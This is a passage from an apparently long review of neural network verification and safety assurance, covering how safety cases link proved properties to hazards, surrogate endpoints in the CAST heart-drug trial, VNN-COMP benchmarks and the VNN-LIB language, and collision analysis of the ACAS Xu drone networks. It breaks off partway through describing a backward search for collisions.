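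Certification of neural networks has mostly grown in scale rather than moved on to harder properties. Mangal and colleagues describe how it advanced from toy problems to the large photographs of ImageNet, but the property was still local robustness, which remains the usual choice in 2026. Exceptions include closed-loop proofs for networks that advise aircraft and attempts to write richer specifications. The software projects could move on to harder properties partly because people had already written down what a compression program or a messaging protocol should do, which nobody has done for recognising a stop sign.

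Two of the defenders' arguments are in tension. Mangal and colleagues justify using numerical distance by arguing that similarity of meaning cannot be formalised. If they are right, better tools can certify larger networks and more kinds of measurable change, such as rotation, but cannot lead to a general proof that a classifier responds to what an image means. A defender who expects such a proof has to give up the claim that meaning cannot be formalised, which is one of the main reasons for settling for small changes today.

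## The view that the link from property to hazard must itself be argued for

Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants tend to judge a proof by the argument that connects it to the hazard. In their view, no one can tell whether a proof that every order is valid JSON is good evidence about wrong doses until someone states how the format affects the dose and defends that statement. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), the validity of a conclusion without a stated justification "remains undefined". The claim that links format to dose therefore needs its own evidence, like any other claim in a safety case.

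### Where aircraft safety breaks down

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on decades of work with critical systems. Robin Bloomfield was also the first author of the TIGARS report on self-driving vehicles. They describe how engineers traditionally make something like an autopilot safe:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the ways sensors fail.
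2. State what the system has to achieve in that environment.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, which engineers call requirements validation.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Put the whole argument together in a safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that failed verification has caused no accident of a modern aircraft, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, testing and automated code analysis and uses little formal proof. Investigators have traced all the failures to requirements validation, often together with mistakes in the steps before it. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a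 single sensor. The developers had not dealt with the hazard of that sensor failing. This gap was in the requirements, so a proof that the software met them would not have helped.

The paper cites no accident records for this sweeping claim. It also describes an industry that already verifies its software slowly and at great expense, so it doesn't show that verification matters little elsewhere. A hospital supplier that hardly tests its product could easily fail at verification. The aircraft record does suggest that once verification is good, the remaining accidents come from the link between requirements and hazards.

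Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about the "guaranteed safe" AI programme of Dalrymple and colleagues. They say it covers only three of the eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. The other steps may be implicit, but Bloomfield and Rushby want hazard analysis, requirements validation and the safety case spelled out, because they consider these the hardest steps and the most likely to fail.

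### Measured claims and useful claims

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method of the same name for writing safety cases, intended to be stricter than existing practice. It splits what an author says about a piece of evidence into a measured claim about what the evidence is, such as "we reviewed the requirements", and a useful claim about what it means, such as "the requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour". The author must justify the step from the first to the second in writing, usually by citing a theory that explains why this kind of measurement supports this kind of conclusion.

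Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate the gap with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would save the most aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the statistician Abraham Wald reasoned that the figures came only from surviving planes and that those hit badly in the engines had not come back, so he advised armouring the engines. Counting the holes more accurately would not have revealed the mistake, which lay in the inference from damage to survival.

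A proof cannot establish the link from property to hazard either. The same paper quotes Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal methods, who wrote that whether a specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

Assurance 2.0 also asks that every step in the argument be deductive, so that the claim above must be true if the claims below it are. Since this rarely holds without further conditions, the author adds a side-claim that states them:

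(side-claim ∧ subclaims) ⇒ parent claim.

For the hospital's assistant, the part of the argument about missing units might look like this:

- Measured claim: the verifier reports that every order the assistant can write has its unit field filled.
- Useful claim: no order from the assistant reaches the pharmacy without a unit.
  - Side-claim: the wards run the version that the developer verified, and no other program changes the orders.
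- Hazard claim: missing units in the assistant's orders cause no wrong doses.

This claim is much narrower than the one in the hospital's first safety case, that valid JSON means fewer wrong doses or none, but it is still open to objection. When a doctor forgets to type a unit, a model that has to fill the field may invent one. The nurse might have phoned the doctor about a blank field, but "mg" looks like an instruction. The hazard claim would still be true, because the unit is no longer missing, but the patient could be worse off.

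Assurance 2.0 calls such an objection a defeater. Anyone can attach one to any part of the argument, and the author must then refute it, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. The objection about invented units would probably require a change to the system, such as a rule that the assistant must ask the doctor for the unit when a request omits it.

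The method also has a way to weigh evidence. One of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which they credit to Keynes, is

log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ],

where C is the useful claim and E the evidence. It compares how probable the claim is with the evidence and without it. In their example, an expert who moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9) gives a value of 0.26 with logarithms to base 10, which they call "rather lukewarm". In the earlier example of a hospital choosing among assistants, the value is 0.70 for the check that 20% pass and 0.02 for the check that 95% pass.

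### Starting from the hazard

An author who starts with a proof and then looks for a hazard to connect it to will usually find one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, starts with the hazards instead. It describes how to take the safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system, identify which of them the machine-learned component must meet, and turn those into requirements that a developer can test or prove.

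Their example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At 50 metres, the component that detects objects must identify people on or near the crossing in their correct positions. A neural network outputs rectangles drawn around objects, so the developers translate this requirement into a rule that no rectangle may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. They also require robustness, for instance that the component works in the range of lighting it will meet and recognises people in any pose.

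Formal proof comes only after that. Hawkins and colleagues require that the formal properties represent the safety requirements sufficiently well in the system's operating environment, and that the developer document why the translation is sufficient. Like Khlaaf and Ryan, they are sceptical of local robustness, since a tolerance in pixel values is little help in predicting how a network will perform in rain. A tolerance is meaningful only once the developer has translated it into terms that matter for the vehicle, such as steering angles.

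For the hospital, the method would start with the hazard, which is a patient receiving ten times the right dose. The assistant's part in preventing this is to write the dose and unit that the doctor asked for. The developer might turn that into a maximum error rate over a representative set of requests, including some with abbreviations, misspellings and missing units. The rule that each field must be filled would be a small part of this requirement, and most of the work would go into meeting the rest.

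AMLAS assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system have set the right safety requirements, and it leaves the argument for this to their safety case. It requires developers to justify the translation into formal properties but offers little help in telling a good justification from a poor one. It is written mainly for classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, using a simulated delivery vehicle as the example. A language model that writes drug orders would need a further adaptation.

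### How much risk a proof removes

A linking claim can be partly true, and a little arithmetic shows how much a partial link is worth. Let r be the probability that the hazard occurs in a year. The proof removes one cause, which accounts for a share s of that risk, and it covers a fraction c of the system's real use. The remaining risk is

r(1 − s·c).

Suppose that the yearly probability that a patient on a ward receives at least ten times the right dose is 0.001. Missing units account for 5% of this risk. The proof covers 40% of orders, because doctors dictate the others through a program that the developer did not verify. Then s·c is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the risk falls from 0.001 to 0.00098. Across 1,000 such wards, the proof would prevent about one overdose every 50 years.

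If the hospital wants to reduce the risk to 0.00001, a hundredth of its original level, s·c has to be at least 0.99. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the proof would have to remove at least 99% of the causes and cover at least 99% of use. With 40% coverage, even a proof that removed every cause would leave a risk of 0.0006.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The proof is sound.
- The model of the system and its environment is correct.
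- The risk from missing units is spread evenly over typed and dictated orders. If all of it came from typed orders, the proof would remove the full 5% and leave 0.00095. If all of it came from dictated orders, the proof would remove nothing.
- The change creates no new causes of wrong doses.

The last assumption is the most fragile because the safety gain is so small. If invented units, or nurses checking tidy orders less carefully, add more than 0.00002 to the yearly risk, the ward is less safe than before.

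In Assurance 2.0, this formula would be a calculation step, and each assumption would be a side-claim open to challenge. The hospital could estimate s from its incident reports and c from its records of how doctors enter orders. Rough figures are often enough. If the true share of missing units is anywhere between 2% and 10%, the remaining risk is between 0.00096 and 0.00099, and throughout that range the hospital needs other safeguards to get close to its target.

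### When an easy measure may replace the outcome

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Waiting to see whether a drug prevents deaths takes years and thousands of patients, so they would like to measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. They call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for when a surrogate may replace the true outcome. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The main condition is

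λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the rate at which the outcome, such as death, occurs at time t, S is the patient's record on the surrogate up to then, and Z is the treatment. In words, once a doctor knows the patient's surrogate readings, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome.

The best-known failure involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave the patient with extra beats that start in the lower chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes how these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood effectively. Suppressing the beats therefore seemed a sensible way to prevent sudden death, and drugs that suppressed them were available.

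The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to find out whether this worked. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes the main comparison, which involved 1,498 patients. All had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and they had reduced pumping function and at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first checked that encainide or flecainide suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

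In 1989, an interim analysis found more deaths among the patients taking the two drugs, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final report, published by Echt, Liebson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, covered an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs suppressed the extra beats but also caused fatal rhythm disturbances. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, ended early for similar reasons.

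CAST fails Prentice's condition because the drugs affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not measure. In terms of the risk formula, the drugs may well have removed one cause of death, but they added a larger one.

A smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, shows how easily researchers can miss this if they look only at the surrogate. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients on the drug whose hearts the researchers could still record had severe rhythm disturbances, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug worked against irregular rhythms. But the recordings came only from survivors, as with Wald's aircraft, and 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide had died, against 1 of 47 on placebo.

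The hospital's format property fails the test. Two assistants might both write valid JSON every time, while one gets the dose wrong once in 10,000 orders and the other once in 100. Anyone who knows which assistant wrote an order can predict errors much better than someone who knows only that the order is valid.

Few medical measures meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* considers it impractical for most trials. It is also stricter than most safety cases need, because it tests whether a measure can fully replace the outcome, whereas a linking claim may be only that a property removes 2% of the risk. CAST shows that even such modest claims can be wrong, since the doctors were mistaken about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

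Doctors also needed a linking claim to apply the CAST result to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that they extended the result too far. Most CAST participants had joined soon after a heart attack, and few had received treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Guidelines nevertheless came to advise against flecainide and related drugs in all forms of structural heart disease, without data on most of those forms.

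### Links written to order

Critics of checkable properties can object that a developer could meet the demand for a linking claim by writing more reassuring prose. A supplier that wants to sell its assistant can surely find an expert to write that well-formed orders reduce errors. Assurance 2.0 cannot detect this automatically. The software that Bloomfield and Rushby's project developed for the method checks that the argument is connected and that every branch ends in evidence or an acknowledged assumption or doubt. It does not interpret the claims, and it treats each step as sound until a person attaches a defeater. The hospital's original linking claim would pass this check as an assumption.

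The heart drugs suggest that the worry is realistic. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the case was one of massive sponsorship bias, in which drug companies' financial interests shaped the research. A well-funded author can supply a plausible mechanism.

Quantifying confidence in a link does not solve the problem either. In a 2017 study that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and got implausible results from every one by altering the inventors' own examples. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending general use of the two simple calculations in their 2024 paper. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) offers a replacement that they say withstands Graydon and Holloway's examples, but they still rely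 mainly on logic and on people challenging the argument.

They reply that a safety case without a stated link depends on judgement just as much, but nobody can see or dispute that judgement. They also want developers to look for problems deliberately. A separate team can write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe, and one strong objection from that team is enough to require more work from the author. Hawkins and colleagues add a more empirical check, in which developers can simulate a system that meets the stated requirements and see whether it behaves safely. The hospital could run last year's requests through the assistant and have pharmacists count the wrong doses among the correctly formatted orders.

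These measures make a false link easier to expose, provided that someone independent has the time and standing to object. A supplier that chooses its own reviewers can still get a bad argument approved. It is less clear how well the measures work in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the systematic use of defeaters is new and needs further evaluation. The support they gave in 2020 was research projects and "some success" in training engineers and managers.

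### Useful proofs delayed

People who prove software correct have the opposite complaint, that arguing from hazards takes a long time and a proof can do good in the meantime. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked AMLAS safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Anthropic's project on open-source libraries exposed hundreds of bugs in a few weeks without a hazard analysis for each library. Its researchers could not have done a complete one, since the same library may end up in a video game or an infusion pump. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar difficulty with general-purpose AI models, whose developers do not know where others will use them.

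A proof needs a linking claim only when someone uses it in a safety case, however, and people can prove properties and fix bugs without one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that software should have some good qualities whatever its purpose, just as the metal in an aircraft part should be of high quality. Freedom from buffer overflows is one such quality. Regulators still certify the aircraft and its engines rather than the metal or the software alone, because the hazards depend on where and how people use the metal and software.

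Assurance 2.0 also lets an author proceed with an incomplete argument. The author can mark a missing link with an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here". Development continues, and everyone who reads the case can see the gap. The hospital could introduce the format check at once and record that nobody has yet shown how much it reduces wrong doses.

The remaining delay comes before the hospital relies on the proof to approve the assistant. If the assistant is already in use, delaying the format check for six months would lose half of its yearly benefit of 0.00002 per ward, which is a good reason to install the check without waiting for the paperwork. Approving a new assistant because of the check is a different decision, since it exposes patients to every cause of wrong doses that the check does not remove.

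## How far verification tools decide which properties get stated

The critics, the defenders and the engineers who ask for linking claims all assume that people tend to state the properties that tools can prove. Khlaaf and Ryan made this judgement about local robustness without counting cases. VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, is the best public record of what researchers ask verifiers to prove. Its benchmarks show that tools influence how people phrase a question and sometimes which system they ask it about. It is harder to show that tools decide the subject of the question.

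### What the competition rewards

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest among 13 tools. The basic unit is an instance, which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For example, one instance could be the two-pixel classifier, the image (0.6, 0.3) with a tolerance of 0.1, and a limit of 100 seconds. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as the same question about a hundred images.

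A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up the results. A proof about an aircraft collision-avoidance system earns the same 10 points as a proof about a randomly generated inequality. This scoring is reasonable in a contest between tools, but it gives nobody a reason to propose properties that are relevant to a hazard.

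Toolmakers also help choose the benchmarks used to compare their tools. A benchmark enters the competition's regular track only if at least half of the tool participants vote for it. Those with fewer votes, but at least one, go into an extended track with its own ranking. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports the first use of this system, with 12 regular and 8 extended benchmarks. By 2026 there were 24 regular and 6 extended.

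At least 13 of the 23 benchmarks that the 2026 report describes have a proposer who also entered a tool that year. The team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed or helped to propose seven.

Proposers also select individual instances by how hard they are for existing tools. For a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image classifier, the α,β-CROWN team removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a simple method could verify. The remaining instances are useful for comparing verifiers, but they provide little evidence of how often such a classifier is robust, because the team removed the clearest robust and non-robust cases.

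### What the 2026 benchmarks ask

The organisers do not sort their benchmarks by type of property. The classification below is original to this text and follows the proposers' descriptions. The 2025 figures come from applying the same rules to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Type of property | 2025 | 2026 | Benchmarks in 2026 |
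|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 10 | 11 | CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, CORA, ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs Recognition, YOLO, MetaRoom, Dist Shift, safeNLP, Challenging Certified Training |
| Other input-output rule | 6 | 6 | ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, ml4acopf, Collins-RUL-CNN, cGAN |
| Closed-loop or control property | 2 | 2 | cersyve, LSNC-ReLU |
| Other (problems made to test the tools) | 4 | 4 | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, ReluSplitter, TLL Verify Bench |
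| No description yet | 3 | 7 | MalBeWare, Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB-YOLO, Adaptive Cruise Control, Isomorphic ACAS Xu, Monotonic ACAS Xu, Smart Turn Multimodal |
| Total | 25 | 30 | |

Local robustness is the most common type of property, with 11 of the 23 described benchmarks, but it is not a majority. The count could be as low as 8 or as high as 14, because six classifications are debatable. Three of the 11 are MetaRoom, Dist Shift and safeNLP, where the classifier must keep its answer under small camera movements, a learned model of image distortion, or rewordings of a sentence, respectively. A strict reader might reserve the term "local robustness" for changes of limited size in the input itself. Three other benchmarks could arguably be added. cGAN also requires a stable output over a small range of inputs, Collins-RUL-CNN mixes robustness with two other kinds of rule, and ReluSplitter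 reuses older benchmarks that mostly concern image classifiers.

Robustness has a larger share if we count instances instead of benchmarks, with 2,227 of 3,618 instances, or 62%. But safeNLP alone supplies 1,080 of the robustness instances, and without it the share is 45%. Counting benchmarks is closer to how the contest is scored, because each benchmark has equal weight in its track's score.

Some other input-output rules are closer to what an engineer might want from the whole system than the stability of a label is. NN4Sys includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and the rule is that the error must stay within a bound. In the ml4acopf benchmark, a network plans the flow of electricity through a grid and must keep violations of physical and operating limits within a tolerance.

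Of the 23 benchmarks, the two on control come closest to hazards. In cersyve, the tool must show that a system that starts in a safe region stays there, for every state within given bounds and not only those near recorded data. LSNC-ReLU concerns whether a controller returns a drone to a stable state. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that another yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems, so two out of 23 understates the work on such properties.

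In 2025 the teams voted 6 of the 10 robustness benchmarks into the regular track, compared with 9 of the 12 others that had a description, which suggests that the vote did not favour robustness. The four robustness benchmarks they left out included VGGNet16, a network with 138 million parameters, so difficulty may have mattered more than the type of property. In 2026 every benchmark with a description reached the regular track.

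The counts show what tool builders practise on, which may influence what developers later put into safety cases. They cannot show how often developers put the same properties into safety cases, because competition entries are not safety claims. For example, nobody proposed the CIFAR100 benchmark, which consists of small photographs in 100 classes, to show that a product would not hurt people.

### Changing the system to suit the tool

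The proposers' notes reveal more than the counts, because several explain what the proposers changed to make verification possible. Some changes did not alter the property being checked. The limits on a power grid involve sines and cosines, which the competition's specification language does not support, so the ml4acopf team built the calculation of each violation into the network. The language also did not allow the LinearizeNN team to compare a network's output with a formula that depends on its input, so they added a connection that copies the input to the output.

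Other changes replaced the system under study. One NN4Sys application used a tree of small networks, in which the first network selects the next. Verifiers did not support the selection step, so the proposers trained one larger network instead. In the YOLO benchmark, a much smaller network replaces the main part of a well-known object detector. The drone benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that the tools need to handle only one simple kind of non-linear operation. A proof of stability therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to the drone would require a bound on the difference between the two.

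The permitted change can also shrink. MetaRoom concerns a practical problem, recognising objects indoors from a robot's moving camera. One example given of the movements covered is a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera will move much further than that between frames.

These are the clearest cases of tools influencing which properties people state, but the counts by property type don't show them. The drone benchmark counts as a control property even though its proof leaves out the real equations of motion. A reader of a safety case who checked only the property type would not notice that omission.

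### What the specification language allows

Competitors write properties in a language called VNN-LIB. A specification describes a counterexample, and the tool searches for an input that fits the description. If no such input exists, the property holds. For local robustness at one image, the specification sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and a counterexample is an input within those limits for which another class scores highest.

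In version 1.0, authors could describe only one network with one input and one output. Suppose the hospital also used a small network f to calculate the highest permitted dose of a drug from a patient's weight w and kidney function k. A pharmacist might require that the limit never falls as weight rises, if kidney function stays the same. A counterexample is a pair of patients with

w ≤ w′, k = k′ and f(w, k) > f(w′, k′).

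This description uses the network twice, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express directly. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that researchers worked around the limit by merging several copies of a network into one file. The merged file differed from the one that would run in practice, and a verifier could not reuse its results about one copy for another.

Version 2.0, which arrived in 2026, allows several networks in one specification. The pharmacist can declare f, declare a second network as equal to it, and compare the two outputs. An author can also declare that two networks have the same structure but different numbers inside, which helps in comparing a network before and after retraining. Specifications can now also describe networks with several inputs and outputs, set conditions on intermediate layers, and state which kind of number the verifier should use. Roy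 and colleagues also gave the language an exact grammar and meaning, which version 1.0 lacked.

Cordeiro and colleagues' 2025 survey of the field helps to show which questions the old version held back. It divides properties into three kinds:

- Geometric properties depend on distances between inputs, without regard to what the inputs mean. Local robustness is the main example.
- Hyper-properties demand a guarantee for any input, not just those near known data. Global robustness, which compares the answers for any two inputs that are close together, is one.
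- Domain-specific properties come from the meaning of the data, such as the "clear of conflict" rule for aircraft.

Version 1.0 of the language could express both local robustness and the aircraft rule, because each concerns one run of one network. Hyper-properties, which compare runs, as the pharmacist's does, needed special tools. The old language was therefore better suited to single-run properties, but it gave robustness no advantage over rules that engineers had written for a particular system.

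The 2026 competition gave the first evidence of the effect of removing the limit. Four of its five new benchmarks exist only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, at least two seem to compare runs of the aircraft networks, one by checking that an output moves in a consistent direction and the other by comparing networks of the same structure. If so, the old language had discouraged people from stating properties they wanted to check, and they stated them in the year the new one appeared.

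All four went into the extended track, which means fewer than half of the participants voted for them. Every regular benchmark also exists in version 1.0, so the main ranking still contains nothing that needs the new features. α,β-CROWN had the top score on all six extended benchmarks, so it must have solved at least some instances of each. But only 6 of the 13 tools appear in that track's ranking, and a team whose tool cannot read a benchmark has little reason to vote for it.

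New tools are also becoming easier to build, which may weaken this constraint. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it came second in both tracks. But version 2.0 of the language keeps the arithmetic of version 1.0, so the sines and cosines of the power grid still have to go inside the network.

### Several definitions of robustness

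Researchers who settle on robustness still have to decide which version to prove. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya et al., 2021) compared four definitions then in use. Each sets a condition on f(x), the list of scores the network assigns to the classes, that must hold for every x within a distance ε of a given input x̂.

| Definition | Condition |
|---|---|
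| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score in f(x) |
| Strong classification robustness | The score of the correct class is above a threshold η, such as 0.52 |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ |

Classification robustness requires local robustness and a correct answer. Standard robustness requires that the scores change by no more than δ. Lipschitz robustness limits their change to L times the change in the input, so a very small change in the image can cause only a very small change in the scores.

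A network can satisfy one definition of robustness and fail another. Suppose a classifier gives an untidy handwritten 7 a score of 51%. If a small change to the image lowers that score to 49% and the answer becomes 9, classification robustness fails, but standard robustness may hold because the scores have barely moved. If the change instead raises the score to 91%, classification robustness holds and standard robustness probably fails. A developer who reports only that a network "is robust" hasn't said whether the proof rules out a changed answer or a large change in score.

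Some of the definitions imply others. A network with Lipschitz robustness also has standard robustness with δ = εL, since the input moves by at most ε. Casadio and colleagues considered Lipschitz robustness the most desirable of the four but also the hardest to interpret, because few people can say what value of L is sensible for photographs.

The researchers tested small networks on pictures of clothing and German road signs, using a verifier called Marabou and 200 test images from each collection. Networks trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness on 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the road signs. None of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image. The networks may have really violated the property, but the researchers also concluded that the verifiers of the time could not yet feasibly check it. To use Marabou at all, they had reduced the first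 layer of their networks from 100 units to 30.

In 2021, these researchers could prove a weaker version of the property but not the version they most wanted. Later work has partly removed this obstacle. Mangal and colleagues prefer networks designed with a Lipschitz limit, which caps how fast their scores can change. The developer gets the stronger property by choosing a network that suits the proof, so the method of verification again influences the system.

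### Counts and rules outside the competition

Published surveys agree that robustness is popular, but they rarely count how many works address each property. *Vehicle* (2022) reports that most work with neural network verifiers had focused on robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls it the most discussed property and lists 39 works that propose a way to verify it. The survey collected only work on robustness, so its count can't be used to calculate what share of all verification work concerns robustness.

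*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a systematic review, allows a rough comparison. It sorts papers by theme and finds 17 on assuring robustness, 13 on the safety properties of physical systems that contain neural networks, and 31, the largest group, on making networks easier to interpret. The gap between 17 and 13 is much smaller than the critics' account would suggest. But the review is seven years old and covers work on control software, where safety properties are more likely to come up, and its themes are broader than individual properties.

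The history of the field suggests that robustness also became popular because researchers lacked other specifications. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verification of neural networks began with controllers and spread to robustness later. In the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, engineers who had designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the first properties, and researchers built a tool that could check them. Photographs came with no such rules and no mathematical definition of which images a camera might produce, so researchers used small regions around known examples as a substitute for that definition. On this account, better verifiers alone would not have led them to choose a different property.

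Regulation may also influence which properties get stated. Collins Aerospace proposed the Collins-RUL-CNN benchmark, which covers networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. The company describes assessing the correctness and robustness of trained networks as a crucial step in showing that they contain no unintended functions, and it links this assessment to approval by certification authorities. It cites a 2023 report on formal methods that it wrote with EASA, the European aviation regulator. If regulators come to expect evidence of robustness, developers will have to supply it whether or not they would have chosen that property themselves. The rules could then keep a preference that began with the tools, even after the tools have improved.

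But the company's benchmark shows that industry asks for more than robustness. One of its rules requires the predicted lifetime to move in the right direction when a measurement changes. Another requires the prediction to fall within an expected range when the measurements are within certain ranges. Engineers who know what a component should do can state such rules, and existing tools can check them.

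### Evidence that would settle the question

The move to VNN-LIB 2.0 is a natural experiment on whether the specification language limits which properties get stated. The organisers hope to use only the new version in 2027. If comparisons between runs then become common in the regular track, the old language was probably what kept them rare. If proposals stay much the same, habit or a lack of specifications is the better explanation. Either result would apply to researchers who enter competitions, and a supplier that has to convince a hospital may behave differently.

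For suppliers, the evidence would have to come from real safety cases. Investigators could collect cases from several industries and list the requirements that follow from each hazard analysis. Independent engineers would then mark which requirements an existing tool could check, without knowing which ones the developer had stated formally. If tools could check 20 of 100 requirements, and developers had formally stated 18 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, the availability of tools would strongly predict which requirements developers state formally.

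That pattern would still be harmless if the safety cases supported the other 76 requirements with good evidence of another kind, such as tests or clinical trials. The investigators would therefore also need to count the requirements that had no evidence and the formal properties that matched no requirement. Large numbers of both would support the critics, because developers would be proving properties that weren't needed to address any hazard while leaving known hazards unaddressed.

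## Whether a proved property predicts freedom from the hazard

The competition's benchmarks show which properties researchers ask tools to prove, but not whether systems with those properties cause less harm. Finding out requires examining both the property and the outcome in the same system, which few people have done. The most complete case is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most of the other evidence comes from verified software that outsiders later searched for faults.

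### Forty-five networks that advise a drone

ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system under development for aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a very large number of encounters and stored the results in a lookup table. The table was so large that researchers trained a set of neural networks to imitate it in about a thousandth of the space. These networks belong to an early prototype but became one of the most popular benchmarks for verification tools.

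The drone receives new advice every second. The advice is either "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary) or a left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). A network calculates it from five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both. The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds).

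Most verification work on ACAS Xu concerns open-loop properties. For example, one property in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. To satisfy this property, a network has to command a turn in that situation.

A drone can collide with another aircraft even if all its networks satisfy this property. The turn may be too weak or come too late, and the next answer may reverse it one second later. The property also does not apply to an intruder that approaches from the side or behind. A network that always answered "weak right" would satisfy the property and make the drone fly a full circle every four minutes, regardless of traffic.

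A network that violates an open-loop property won't necessarily cause a collision, either. Another property in the same set requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest of the five scores when an intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate it, one of them on at least 2.35% of the inputs the property covers. These networks recommend the answer with the lowest score, so a violation means that the network ranks doing nothing last when there is little immediate danger. The likely result is an unnecessary turn. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes the same property as forbidding the network to recommend "clear of conflict", which is a different requirement.

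### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked for the hazard itself. They counted as a collision any moment when the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision. Their method works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft and the last advice.
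2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If no earlier states remain, the collisions in this cell cannot happen. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision.
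5. Replay that encounter in the original system, without rounding. If it does not end in a collision there, make the grid finer and search again.

Because of the rounding, or quantisation, the researchers only had to run the networks on a finite list of inputs. They did not have to reason about what happens inside a network, so the method works for networks of any size or design. Their first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells.

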